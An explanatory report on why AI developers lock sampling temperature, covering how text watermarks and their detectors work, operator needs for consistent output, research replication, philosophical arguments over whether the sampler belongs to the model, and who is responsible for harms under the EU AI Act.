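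Simplicity seems a more plausible reason for fixing the temperature. A model with five effort levels has five configurations to test at one temperature, but 55 if operators can choose among eleven temperatures. Fixing the temperature also avoids complaints from customers who chose a bad value. Simplicity would explain why Anthropic's rule covers requests without reasoning, and why several other controls disappeared from its API around the same time.

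A developer might also close the setting to hinder rivals who train on its model's output, since a low temperature gives them cleaner text to learn from. This would be a small obstacle, because rivals can sample several answers at the default setting and keep the correct ones.

### How a watermark uses the sampler

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers can't see but a detector with the right key can find. Anthropic's method changes the source of randomness the sampler draws from. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can check a record of the game afterwards.

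Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed. It uses the seed to compute a number for each candidate token, and the sampler favours tokens with high numbers. These numbers look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them.

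A simple scheme in this family gives each token a number r between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. With the three-token example at T = 1, one step might look like this:

| Token | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.000002 |

B wins here, but after different preceding words the numbers would differ, and A would usually win. Over many contexts, the exponent 1/p makes each token win at a rate exactly equal to its probability, so the output looks like ordinary sampling to a reader without the key. SynthID-Text picks the winner by a different rule.

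The detector needs the text and the key. At each position, it recomputes r for the token that appears and adds −ln(1 − r) to a running total. In text written without the key, r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so each token adds 1 on average. Watermarked text contains more tokens with high r than chance would produce. Token B in the example above adds 2.30, and if every step had the example's probabilities, each watermarked token would add 1.64 on average.

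Over 100 tokens, unmarked text would score about 100, give or take 10, and marked text about 164. A gap that large almost never arises by chance. Over 10 tokens, unmarked text would score about 10, give or take 3, and marked text about 16, a gap that arises by chance much more often. This is why Anthropic warns that detection doesn't work well on short passages.

The method also needs more than one plausible token to choose from. If A has a probability of 1, it is chosen whatever its r is, and the position carries no information. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one right continuation. Code and factual passages therefore carry less of the mark, and a proofread document may carry too little to detect, because nearly all the words are the human author's.

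Lowering the temperature weakens the watermark for the same reason. In the example, the average score per token falls from 1.64 at T = 1 to 1.35 at T = 0.5, so detecting the watermark with the same confidence would require about three times as much text. At T = 0 the average is 1, the same as for unmarked text. Top-p and top-k also weaken the watermark when they remove alternatives.

The effect on quality seems small. Anthropic found no impact on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. It also cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind watermarked part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

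### The European rules and Anthropic's footnote

The EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. In July 2026 Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which has about 190 signatories. Claude models launched in the EU on or after August 2 carry a watermark from their first day, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Providers had until December 2 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

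The watermark applies worldwide, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that customers can't turn it off. Raschka asked why Anthropic didn't limit it to users in the EU, since it requires no retraining. A reader replied that a provider can't know where a text will end up. Anthropic's explanation is that it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

In a footnote, Anthropic says outputs from six older models (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) "may not reliably carry the text watermark" if temperature, top-p or top-k has a non-default value. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic attached the footnote only to Sonnet 4.6, when the other five had no text watermark yet. Anthropic doesn't give the cause, but based on the arithmetic above, it may be that a lower temperature or a truncated list leaves fewer choices for the key to determine.

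Given the footnote, a company that still runs one of these models, such as Haiku 4.5, at a temperature of 0 and needs its text to carry the mark may have to give up either the setting or the mark.

Opus 4.7 and later models have no such footnote, and Anthropic rejects non-default sampling values on them. No source says that Anthropic closed the settings to protect the watermark. Anthropic closed them on Opus 4.7 in April, three months before it signed the code. It could have been preparing for the law, or it could have had other reasons and found later that the restriction helped. Google stopped applying the values in July, shortly before the August date, and doesn't cite the watermark as a reason either.

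Watermarking can't explain the whole trend. OpenAI has refused temperature changes on reasoning models since o1 in 2024, and Axios reported that OpenAI's watermarking efforts focused mainly on images and audio. A watermark also doesn't require one exact temperature. A developer could set a minimum and let users choose any temperature above it, or accept a weaker watermark at low temperatures, as Anthropic does for its older models.

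### Repeatable output

The forum complaint is good evidence of what operators object to, but not of what rival companies offer. Its table of competitors lists full control of temperature for Claude Opus 4.8, but that model returns an error for non-default values, according to Agentpedia's *API Migration*, a guide for programmers. The complaint's most frequent objection is about consistency. Support bots in regulated industries, automated software tests and programs that extract data from documents all used low temperatures to get the same output each time.

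Anthropic's reply that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs is correct for its own models. However, Cohere's guide *Temperature* says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". Cohere may run its models differently, or the guide may be simplifying. Google Cloud also warns that outputs can vary slightly at temperature 0, which supports Anthropic's reply.

Although a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical replies, operators can still lose useful consistency without it. Suppose a reply contains 20 tokens with the example's probabilities. At T = 1, two replies to the same request would match about once in 700,000 pairs. If small numerical differences changed one reply in 20 at a temperature of 0, the other 19 would still be identical. Operators can work with a test suite that has an occasional mismatch, but not one where the text changes on every run.

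The suggested substitutes are only partial. The *Model Migration Guide* recommends low effort and a tighter prompt for operators who wanted determinism. At low effort the model samples fewer tokens, so two runs have fewer places to diverge. On a hard question, though, it may also give more wrong answers, which vary more than right ones.

For short answers, an operator can recover most of what temperature 0 gave by taking a majority vote over several replies. If the model writes "approve" 73% of the time and "reject" 27%, the majority of five replies is "approve" 87% of the time, and the majority of 25 is "approve" about 99% of the time. A 25-reply vote takes 25 requests instead of one, and voting doesn't work for long texts because no two match.

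A developer could also accept a seed, which would offer repeatability without letting operators set the temperature. In an example from Cohere, a model asked twice for a random word with the same seed gives "onomatopoeia" both times. A seed doesn't change the probabilities, so accepting one wouldn't conflict with a claim that the model works best at its default temperature. The seed would have to be combined with the watermark's key, since both determine the random numbers.

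In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, two customers said they had returned to GPT-4.1, one because GPT-5 was unreliable for them and the other because GPT-5-nano gave them too little control. One of them also said the missing temperature setting had unexpectedly broken their code.

### Varied drafts

Other operators wanted more randomness. According to *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, marketing teams raised the temperature for more surprising copy, and game developers tuned it so that characters sounded natural without becoming erratic. Operators also commonly generated versions of a text at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 and tested which performed best.

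Here too, the replacement is to ask for variety in the prompt. The *Model Migration Guide* suggests lines such as "Vary your phrasing and structure across responses" and, for visual design, asking the model to propose four directions. For generating ideas, this may well work better than raising the temperature. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives at every token, including the bad ones, while an operator who requests four directions is asking for differences that matter to the reader.

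An instruction to vary across responses is less effective when an operator sends separate requests, because the model has no access to its other responses. Operators can put a different theme, persona or random word in each prompt, but this takes more work than changing a sampling setting and alters the content as well as the randomness.

In *GPT-5 models*, two OpenAI customers had complaints that no single default would resolve. One expected outputs to become more alike without a presence penalty, which they called terrible for writing content. The other thought GPT-5's temperature was much too high and made its writing nonsensical.

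The forum user who complained also argues that low temperatures save money by producing shorter answers. That is doubtful for reasoning models, which may loop at low temperatures and write far more.

### Research replication and testing

Researchers normally report the temperature they used so that others can repeat the experiment. According to the forum complaint, nobody can properly reproduce a study of a model whose settings are locked and undisclosed.

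A lock does help replication in one way. Every request runs at the same setting, so a difference between two teams' results can't come from one using 0.7 and the other 1.0. Replication also doesn't require identical outputs, because a team can sample each question many times and compare averages.

This works only if the developer keeps the setting fixed. A company that won't disclose its temperature can change it without anyone knowing, and the resulting shift in scores could look like a change in the model. Comparing model generations also becomes harder. Suppose a paper reports 60% accuracy for an older model at a temperature of 0, and its successor scores 57% at the only setting available. More samples would make the 57% more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of the difference came from the sampling settings.

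Services that ignore the setting cause a worse problem. A researcher who runs old code on Gemini 3.6 Flash may report that results were produced at temperature 0 when the model used Google's default.

Hosted models were never ideal for replication, because developers retire them. Once Anthropic retires a model, nobody can repeat an experiment on it through Anthropic's API at any temperature. Researchers who need exact replication have good reason to prefer downloaded weights, which they can keep and run at any sampling settings.

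The complaint's author also argues that safety researchers need to test a model across a range of temperatures. For operators, the most relevant test is at the one available setting, because that is the setting their users will get. When operators can set the temperature, an evaluator may test at one setting while the service runs at another.

Researchers lose more than operators. La Rosa and Larsen could each run the same weights at several temperatures and see what changed. Outsiders cannot do this with Gemini 3.6 Flash or Claude Opus 5.5, so they cannot test Google's main stated reason for the restriction, which is that Gemini reasons best at the default settings.

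## Whether the sampler counts as part of the system

"Part of the system" can mean at least four things, so people could disagree about whether the sampler is part of Gemini even if Google published measurements showing that Gemini reasons best at its default temperature.

The claim that the sampler is part of the system can mean that training shaped the rest of the model around the sampler, that the model fails without it, or that only the developer may change the sampler. It can also mean that the same weights with a different sampler are a different AI.

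The sampler could plausibly be part of the trained system or a control on a model that is already complete. The answer could also depend on whether "the system" means the weights, the policy or the product a company serves.

### Cases where the criteria disagree

A hosting company might serve R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under a contract that fixes the temperature at 0.6, so the operator would have no authority over the setting. But DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on this model, so no rollout temperature shaped it.

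DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with top-p sampling, but anyone who runs the weights on their own server can turn top-p off.

A model's functioning and its training history can also give different answers about whether the sampler is part of the system. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often loops on AIME problems under greedy decoding, so it needs some randomness even though it never went through reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B learned from sampled text but rarely loops on the same problems.

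| Model and setting | Did reinforcement learning use it? | What happens without it? | May the operator change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, temperature of 0.6 under contract | No | Loops in 49% of greedy responses | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, top-p | Yes | Not known | Yes |
| QwQ-32B, random sampling | Yes | Loops in 4% of greedy responses | Yes |

The table omits identity because identity can't be measured. Whether QwQ-32B is still the same AI under greedy decoding depends on what counts as the AI.

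It also matters whether a claim is about the sampler or about its setting. A model needs a sampler to turn its probabilities into text, but it doesn't need a temperature of exactly 0.6. Several of the arguments below hold for the sampler but not for its setting.

### The case for including the sampler

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of this answer for reasoning models, so the argument here is this report's own. Reinforcement learning rewards sampled text, so it favours weights that do well in combination with a sampler. On this view, the gains from reinforcement learning belong to the weights and the sampler together.

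Work on what people talk to when they use a chatbot adds some support for counting the sampler as part of the system. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that the philosopher David Chalmers requires, among other things, that the thing we talk to actually process the inputs and produce the outputs. A network that outputs only probabilities doesn't meet that requirement, so whatever meets it must include something that picks the tokens.

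Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds it obvious that we talk to a combination of the weights, the conversation so far and the inference algorithm (the procedure that runs the model and chooses its tokens). But later in the essay, Congdon describes each token as the result of the preceding text and the weights and leaves out the algorithm, so even someone who includes the sampler in principle can overlook it.

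The argument from reinforcement learning is weaker than it seems. Training adjusts the weights while the temperature typically stays fixed, so the temperature is a condition of training. The checking program and the training questions were conditions too, and nobody counts them as parts of R1. A defender can fairly reply that the sampler is still used when the model is deployed, whereas the checker isn't. But that reply relies on how the system functions as well as how it was trained. It would also make the template used in R1-Zero's training part of the system, if the deployed model uses the same one.

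A bigger problem is deciding which sampler to include. R1's recommended temperature differs from both of its training temperatures, so if the exact setting is part of the system, anyone who follows DeepSeek's advice is running a system that DeepSeek never trained. The claim that the sampler is part of the system is believable if any roughly suitable setting counts, but then it doesn't give a developer a reason to insist on one exact setting.

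The argument also fails if the trainer fully corrects for the sampler's temperature, because there is then no special reason to count the rollout temperature as part of the system.

### The case for a control on a complete model

Derek Shiller takes the most direct published position on the question in an essay for the research organisation Rethink Priorities about how chatbots differ from human conversation partners. Shiller describes the sampling strategy as a simple script that "utilizes but doesn't constitute the relevant mind". A sampler is a short, hand-written program, unlike the network, which developers spend enormous sums to train. An operator can replace the sampler in the middle of a response without changing the network's weights.

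Shiller imagines odd replacements for the usual sampler, such as one that always takes the third most likely token, or one that picks whichever continuation a focus group likes best. Each would produce very different text, but given the same preceding text, the network would compute the same next-token probabilities. Shiller concludes that the choice of sampler has more to do with what we want from the model than with the model itself.

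The way companies run these models strengthens the case. When a conversation moves to another server, the software usually feeds the transcript through the model again to rebuild its internal state. Beckmann and Butlin point out that this repeats essentially the same computation without any sampling, because the tokens already exist. They argue that the rebuilt states include something like beliefs and plans. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet, and a representation of the final word, "rabbit", became active before Claude began the second line. If a model's mind consists of states like these, the model can have a mind while reading a transcript, with no sampler running.

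Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call temperature an internal property of the way a model generates tokens, although the model's ignorance of its own temperature might suggest that the sampler is outside it. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. It answered "low" after writing a plain sentence at 0.5 and "high" after writing a strange one at 1.5. They count these correct answers as a minimal form of introspection.

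In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them, and says they have a fever. They tested four OpenAI and Google models at temperatures from 0 to 2. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and no better than chance.

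This is roughly what one would expect, because temperature affects the network only through the text. In principle, a model could do better than an outsider by comparing the tokens in the text with the probabilities it had computed for them, but a single short sentence gives it little to compare. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which discusses the same dispute, also calls temperature an internal configuration parameter. A model's lack of access to its temperature doesn't show that this is wrong, since people can't sense their blood type either, and it is still a fact about them.

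Shiller's other reasons are also weaker than they look. The shortness of the sampler's script proves little, because a simple component can still be part of a system. More importantly, each token the sampler draws becomes part of the input for the next step, so in a long response it affects almost everything the network goes on to compute. In Shiller's own account of high temperatures, one unlikely token makes the model's next prediction less certain, which makes further unlikely tokens more probable, until the text is arbitrary. The rebuilt states on the new server also depend on a transcript produced partly by a sampler.

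Shiller grants in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback involves sampling responses, but still considers it a matter of predicting scripts. This is less convincing for reasoning models, because R1-Zero's training rewarded correct answers whether or not anyone would have predicted the text that led to them.

One set of weights often works well at several settings, and Qwen recommends different temperatures for different tasks. People who consider the sampler separate from the model can also cite these facts, which are good evidence that no single value is essential. But they don't show that the sampler is separate, because a part can be adjustable, as a camera's aperture is.

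### A dial turn and a weight edit

Changing the temperature has the same effect on the output as rescaling the last layer's weights. Since the weights are part of the model, one could argue that the sampler is too.

But few people would say that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.9 creates a new model. If it doesn't, then dividing the last weight matrix by 0.9 doesn't either, since the effect on the output is the same, and some edits to the weights are only adjustments. The equivalence shows that the two changes should be judged alike on functioning, but it doesn't show whether either one creates a new model.

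Beckmann and Butlin describe a case similar to temperature. Researchers can change a model's apparent personality while it runs by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, a technique called steering. Fine-tuning can also add such a list, in which case the two methods are equivalent. Engineers can therefore sometimes get the same behaviour from either the weights or the software around them, so the contents of the weights file are a poor guide to what belongs to the model. This counts against the simplest version of the control answer, in which the file is the model and everything else is a control.

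The equivalence between changing the temperature and editing the weights is not evidence about training history, because neither change took place during training. It also doesn't determine who may make either change, since a licence could forbid people to modify the weights and still let them choose any temperature. The equivalence covers only temperature, not top-p or top-k.

### A test from the philosophy of mechanisms

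The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for components in his book on explanation in neuroscience, *Explaining the Brain* (2007). According to *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* on The Brains Blog, the test requires that the component be part of the whole and that the two be mutually manipulable, meaning that intervening on either one can change what the other does.

If the whole is a system that answers exam questions in writing, the sampler meets the criterion in both directions. Changing the sampler changes the answers, as La Rosa's tests at high temperature showed. Changing the question can also change what the sampler does, since a harder one may require it to draw many more tokens, often from more even probabilities.

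Changing an ordinary temperature setting changes the model's answers, but a setting of 0.6 stays at 0.6 however hard the question is. Because the influence runs in only one direction, the setting looks more like a property of a component than a component itself.

Some samplers set the temperature automatically instead of using a fixed value. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, built a system that uses a model's hidden states to classify the social situation and sets the temperature to match. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With this system, the conversation and the temperature can each affect the other, although Llama's original training didn't include it. It is also harder to say who has authority over the temperature, because no person picks the value for a particular reply, but whoever runs the software can remove the system.

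The test's first condition is that the component is part of the whole, so somebody has to decide what the whole is before applying it. If the whole is the network that computes probabilities for a given text, the sampler isn't part of it. The test is also too permissive to show that the sampler has a special place in a reasoning model. Cutting the power to the processors changes the answers, and a harder question makes the processors use more power, so the power supply passes the test as easily as the sampler does.

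Philosophers also disagree about whether the test makes sense. Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected that nobody can intervene on a whole independently of its parts. The exam example has this problem, because a harder question affects the sampler only by changing the logits. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich defended a revised version that relies on matching experiments at the two levels. Baumgartner and Casini reject that version as well in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. The sampler passes the test, but given this dispute, that is at best suggestive evidence that it is part of the system.

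### Whether it is the same AI afterwards

Accounts of what people talk to in a language model rarely discuss temperature, but most of them imply something about it.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though many machines around the world take turns running it. Chalmers calls the entity a thread, which is a series of running copies of a model, each taking over the conversation's history from the one before. On this view, switching to a different model doesn't end a thread, so changing the temperature wouldn't either.

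Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models brings in a new mind. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results that only it can use, so a replacement model has to start again from the transcript. They prefer to identify the AI with one model's processing of one conversation, which they call a virtual instance. Changing the temperature doesn't change the stored results, so on their view the same mind continues.

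Their view has an odd consequence when combined with the equivalence. If someone divides only the last matrix by 0.9, the weights change, so by their definition the result is a new model and therefore a new mind. But the stored results come from the layers below, and the edited model could keep using them, so the reasoning behind the definition implies that it is the same mind. The reasoning seems a better guide than the definition here, since changing the temperature setting would have the same effect as the edit.

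Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, separates the thing that responds from its character, a recognisable way of responding. Listeners can recognise a new guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour even when someone else plays it, and Loi suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that a reply can be typical of Claude in the same way. If this is right, a small change of temperature would leave the character as it was, while a temperature high enough to produce strings of unrelated words would destroy it, even though the thread continued. This would matter more if characters have minds. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against the view that they are only the user's projections.

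Loi also summarises an account by Ferrario, in which an AI system remains the same artefact as long as it is equally trustworthy for its purpose, whatever it is physically made of. On this account, identity depends on test results. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would probably become a different artefact at temperature 0, because it loops so often at that setting. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B might remain the same artefact for answering factual questions, since its answers were about as complete at temperature 0 as at 1.

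| What the AI is taken to be | Does a new temperature make it a different AI? |
|---|---|
| The weights | No |
| The policy | Yes, however small the change |
| A virtual instance or a thread | No |
| A character | Only if its way of responding is no longer recognisable |
| An artefact with a certain trustworthiness | Only if it becomes more or less reliable |

Defining the system by its policy is the strictest standard, and it is too strict for most purposes. Changing a sampling setting from 1.0 to 0.99 creates a new policy, but so did each of the 10,400 steps in R1-Zero's training. This standard is useful mainly when exact behaviour matters, such as when reproducing a benchmark score.

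### Weights, policy and product

According to the third answer, people who disagree about whether the sampler is part of the system often mean different things by "system". The weights do not include the sampler. The policy includes the sampler's temperature and truncation by definition. The served product includes a sampler, along with the hardware, the template and the safety filters.

A practical question usually makes clear whether the weights, the policy or the product matters. A company that wants to know whether a rival has stolen its model should compare weights. A researcher who can't reproduce a published score needs the policy. A customer who complains that a service has changed is talking about the product. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) already distinguishes models from "the systems in which they are embedded".

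A developer's refusal to accept a new temperature determines who can change the setting, but it is weak evidence of what the weights need. It doesn't make the sampler part of the model. If it did, GPT-5.4's sampler would start or stop being part of the model whenever an operator turned reasoning on or off.

For the product, though, refusing other sampling settings can matter. If the product is whatever the company agrees to supply, a fixed setting can be part of it, as a speed limiter is part of a hired van. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 service, with its fixed temperatures, was a different product from a service that ran the same weights at any temperature the customer chose.

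European law makes a similar distinction. Under Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The recital doesn't mention samplers, but a sampler fits the description, because a language model can't write anything without one. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret "machine-based system" broadly enough to include quantum computers, so a sampler is unlikely to be excluded for being a simple script.

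However, the same recital blurs the line between model and system. It lists APIs among the ways to put a *model* on the market, but the text an API returns has already been through a sampler, so the customer gets the legal "model" with a sampler attached. The recital also recognises that people can modify or fine-tune a model into a new one. An operator who rescales the last layer might therefore have a new model in law, while one who gets identical output by changing the temperature has only reconfigured a system. This may not matter much for legal purposes, but it means the Act's categories can't settle what a reasoning model really consists of.

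### Which text counts as the AI's own

People attribute text to an AI for different reasons, and the sampler matters more for some of them than for others.

A single response is poor evidence of what a model's weights contain. Shiller gives the example of a model trained mostly on libertarian writing, with a few socialist texts. After "taxation is", the model might give "theft" a high probability and "just" a lower one. A sampler that always picks the most likely word would never output "just" there, although the model has to keep track of both possibilities. The probabilities, or many responses at several temperatures, are better evidence. Shiller therefore advises caution about inferring a model's internal states from long stretches of its text.

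For reasoning models, responses sampled near the training temperature are better evidence of the system's behaviour than other responses, because they show what the developer's training selected. At a temperature of 2, the sampler draws many tokens that hardly ever appeared in a training rollout, so the reward had little chance to make them more or less likely. An evaluator who finds a disturbing response at that temperature has learned something about the weights, but not much about the behaviour that training produced. Most developers haven't disclosed their rollout temperatures, which weakens this argument for their models.

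Loi points out that where a text came from is a separate question from whether it is typical of its source. Llama generated the strings of unrelated words that La Rosa collected at high temperature, and it would be misleading either to attribute them to another source or to quote them as typical of Llama.

Some philosophers would say that none of this text is the AI's own in the way a person's statement is. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, the AI doesn't assert the output at any temperature. A company could still be responsible for the output, as it can be for a faulty gauge.

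### Who answers for output at an altered setting

None of the sources discussed here covers who is responsible when a changed sampling setting leads to harm. The most natural principle is that whoever controls a setting should be responsible for it, which makes authority the most important of the four criteria for this question. An operator who raises an open setting against the developer's advice should be held responsible for the extra harm, whether or not the sampler counts as part of the model.

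One can estimate the extra harm caused by changing the temperature. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 20 of every 1,000 replies at the recommended temperature and in 30 at the operator's. The change accounts for about 10 of the 30, although nobody can tell which 10. The developer is still responsible for the 20 per 1,000 at the temperature it recommended. If the rate had risen from 1 to 30, nearly all the blame for the setting's effects would move to the operator. Finding these numbers requires testing both settings, which only the developer can do on a service with a fixed temperature.

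A developer that fixes the sampling settings takes on responsibility for them. It can no longer blame a bad answer on the customer's choice of temperature, although the customer still chose to use the model for that task. A developer that lets customers choose the settings keeps some responsibility too. If it accepts any temperature from 0 to 2, it can expect some customers to try 2, and it should at least warn them if the model breaks down at that temperature.

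Defaults complicate this, because the operator may not have chosen a temperature. The developer effectively chose it if the serving software applies the value in the developer's configuration file, but the hosting company chose it if its software ignores that file and uses its own default. When a service ignores the temperature the operator set, as Google's does for Gemini 3.6 Flash, anyone investigating an incident from the operator's records could blame the wrong party.

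The European Union's AI Act (2024) distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Under a rule that could apply to sampling settings, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. Changing the temperature within a range the provider had assessed would hardly qualify. Setting it far outside that range might, if this made the system unreliable enough to break the Act's requirements. Under this reading, which is only one possible reading, the provider's documentation of its tested settings would be important evidence in a dispute.
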